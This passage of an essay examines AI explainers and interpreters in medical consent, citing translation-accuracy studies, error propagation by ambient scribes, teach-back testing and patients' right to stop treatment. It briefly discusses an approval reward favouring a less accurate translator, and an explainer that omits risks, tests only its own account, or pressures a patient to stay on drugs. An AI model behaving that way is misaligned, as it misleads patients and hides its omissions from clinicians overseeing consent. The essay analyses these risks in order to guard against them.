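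Other systems do better. *Evaluating LingualAI* reports that an AI interpreter scored 4.70 for preserving meaning, compared with 4.82 for certified human interpreters, and treats the difference as negligible. The AI was clearly worse on clarity, at 4.36 compared with 4.88, and somewhat worse on completeness. A patient needs all three from an explainer, and omissions are the hardest for her to notice.

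*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* shows why the consenting person's opinion of the explainer is a poor guide to its accuracy. Professional medical interpreters gave ChatGPT a median accuracy score of 5 out of 5 and the app UD Talk a score of 2. When 14 Japanese speakers without that training rated their satisfaction, ChatGPT scored 2 and UD Talk 5. An approval reward based on the speakers' ratings would favour the less accurate translator.

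A second AI may also preserve the first one's mistakes. *Ambient scribes* are programs that listen to an appointment and write the clinical note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* planted 20 interpreting errors in simulated appointments and found that one company's scribe copied 11 into the note and another's copied 12. One scribe copied 8 of the 10 errors in what the patient had said and the other copied all 10, but both copied far fewer of the errors in what the doctor had said.

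Given Manson and O'Neill's position, that result is especially worrying. If the explainer drops the patient's condition that the drugs must stop when she starts forgetting things, the scribe will probably record unconditional consent, and the record will appear to confirm the explainer's version. The patient should read or hear the exact terms of her consent before the scribe enters them in her file.

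### Testing what she has understood

Patients' reports of their own understanding are unreliable, so hospitals can test it. Hays and colleagues recommend that advocates ask donors to restate the required facts and explain the risks in their own words. Doctors call a version of this *teach-back*. If the patient's answer is wrong, they explain and ask again.

Asking patients to repeat the main facts before signing has had a modest measured effect on surgical consent. In a randomised trial in US veterans' hospitals, published by Aaron Fink and colleagues in 2010, patients who had to do this scored only about 3 percentage points higher on a comprehension test than patients who did not. Repeating facts back may be more useful for finding the patients who need another explanation than for raising the average score.

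A patient can also repeat a sentence without knowing what it implies. She might say "1 in 50 have lasting memory loss" and still expect her memory to recover when she stops taking the drugs. It would be better to ask her to predict what would happen to her memory if she stopped in the third month, or what she would gain and lose by taking the milder version. Mayne and colleagues test explanations of AI models in much the same way.

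The questions that test the patient's understanding must not be based on the explainer's account. If the explainer never mentioned memory loss and also wrote the test, the patient could answer every question correctly without knowing about memory loss. Gerger and colleagues could detect lay interpreters' failures because their questions covered standard facts about anaesthesia, regardless of what the interpreter had passed on, and because professional interpreters put the questions to both groups. For the regimen, the questions could come from the tested template that every patient receives, with additions from an explainer that took no part in the conversation.

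The explainer's understanding of the patient also needs testing. In *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations*, an app translated between 83.5 and 95.4 per cent of paragraphs correctly. Users checked the app's transcript of their words and repeated a paragraph whenever they saw a mistake, which raised the number of correct paragraphs by 2.8 to 17.5 per cent. Showing the patient the explainer's version of her question, as Fouilhé and colleagues' planning software did, would help her catch misheard words, but not a false answer to a question the explainer heard correctly.

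If the patient fails the test, somebody should explain again, but only a limited number of times. On Dougherty's account, she can take responsibility for failing to grasp a minor side effect, so a wrong answer about an occasional rash shouldn't keep her from a treatment she wants. But she shouldn't be treated if she gets wrong whether the memory loss is permanent. A single pass mark for the whole test would treat those two mistakes as equal.

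Even a patient who passes may soon forget the facts. *Clinical Outcomes, Risk Communication, and Follow-Up After Living Kidney Donation* reports that donors recalled little of several parts of the counselling they received before the operation. The study rightly cautions that this isn't direct evidence of poor disclosure, because donors may have forgotten what they were told, but a donor who has forgotten a risk still can't watch for it.

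### The right to stop

Hays and colleagues say advocates should tell donors that they may withdraw and help them do so, including with what to tell the intended recipient. Advocates may also suggest a "cooling off" period to a donor who is torn. Hays and colleagues advise against relying on a single meeting, because a donor's understanding and willingness can change.

A kidney donor's right to withdraw ends with the operation, whereas a patient on a course of drugs can stop at any time. How much the right to stop protects her depends on whether the harm gives any warning. Suppose the drugs cause lasting memory loss in 1 in 50 patients, and half of those patients have small lapses early enough that stopping would prevent it. A patient who recognizes the lapses and stops in time lowers her risk to 1 in 100, while one who doesn't know about them still faces the full risk, despite having the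 same right to stop. The warning signs are therefore material information, and so is the chance that stopping the drugs would shorten her life.

Her refusal should also count for more than her agreement. Dougherty holds that the conditions for effectively saying no are less demanding than those for saying yes. A thumbs-down from the refugee would make moving her harder to justify, even though her thumbs-up doesn't justify it. If the patient asks to stop the drugs because she feels "not quite herself", the hospital shouldn't make her pass a test first. The explainer can tell her what she would be giving up, but it shouldn't keep her on the drugs while it tries to persuade her.

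A right to withdraw can't make up for a risk that nobody mentioned at the start, since some patients will lose memory before they have any reason to object. Memory loss could also keep the patient from using that right. By the third month she may not notice that she is forgetting things, or may not remember that she had meant to stop if she did. Before she starts, the explainer should ask her who will watch for lapses and what she wants that person to do about them. A nurse could then test her memory each month and remind her of the condition she set for stopping.
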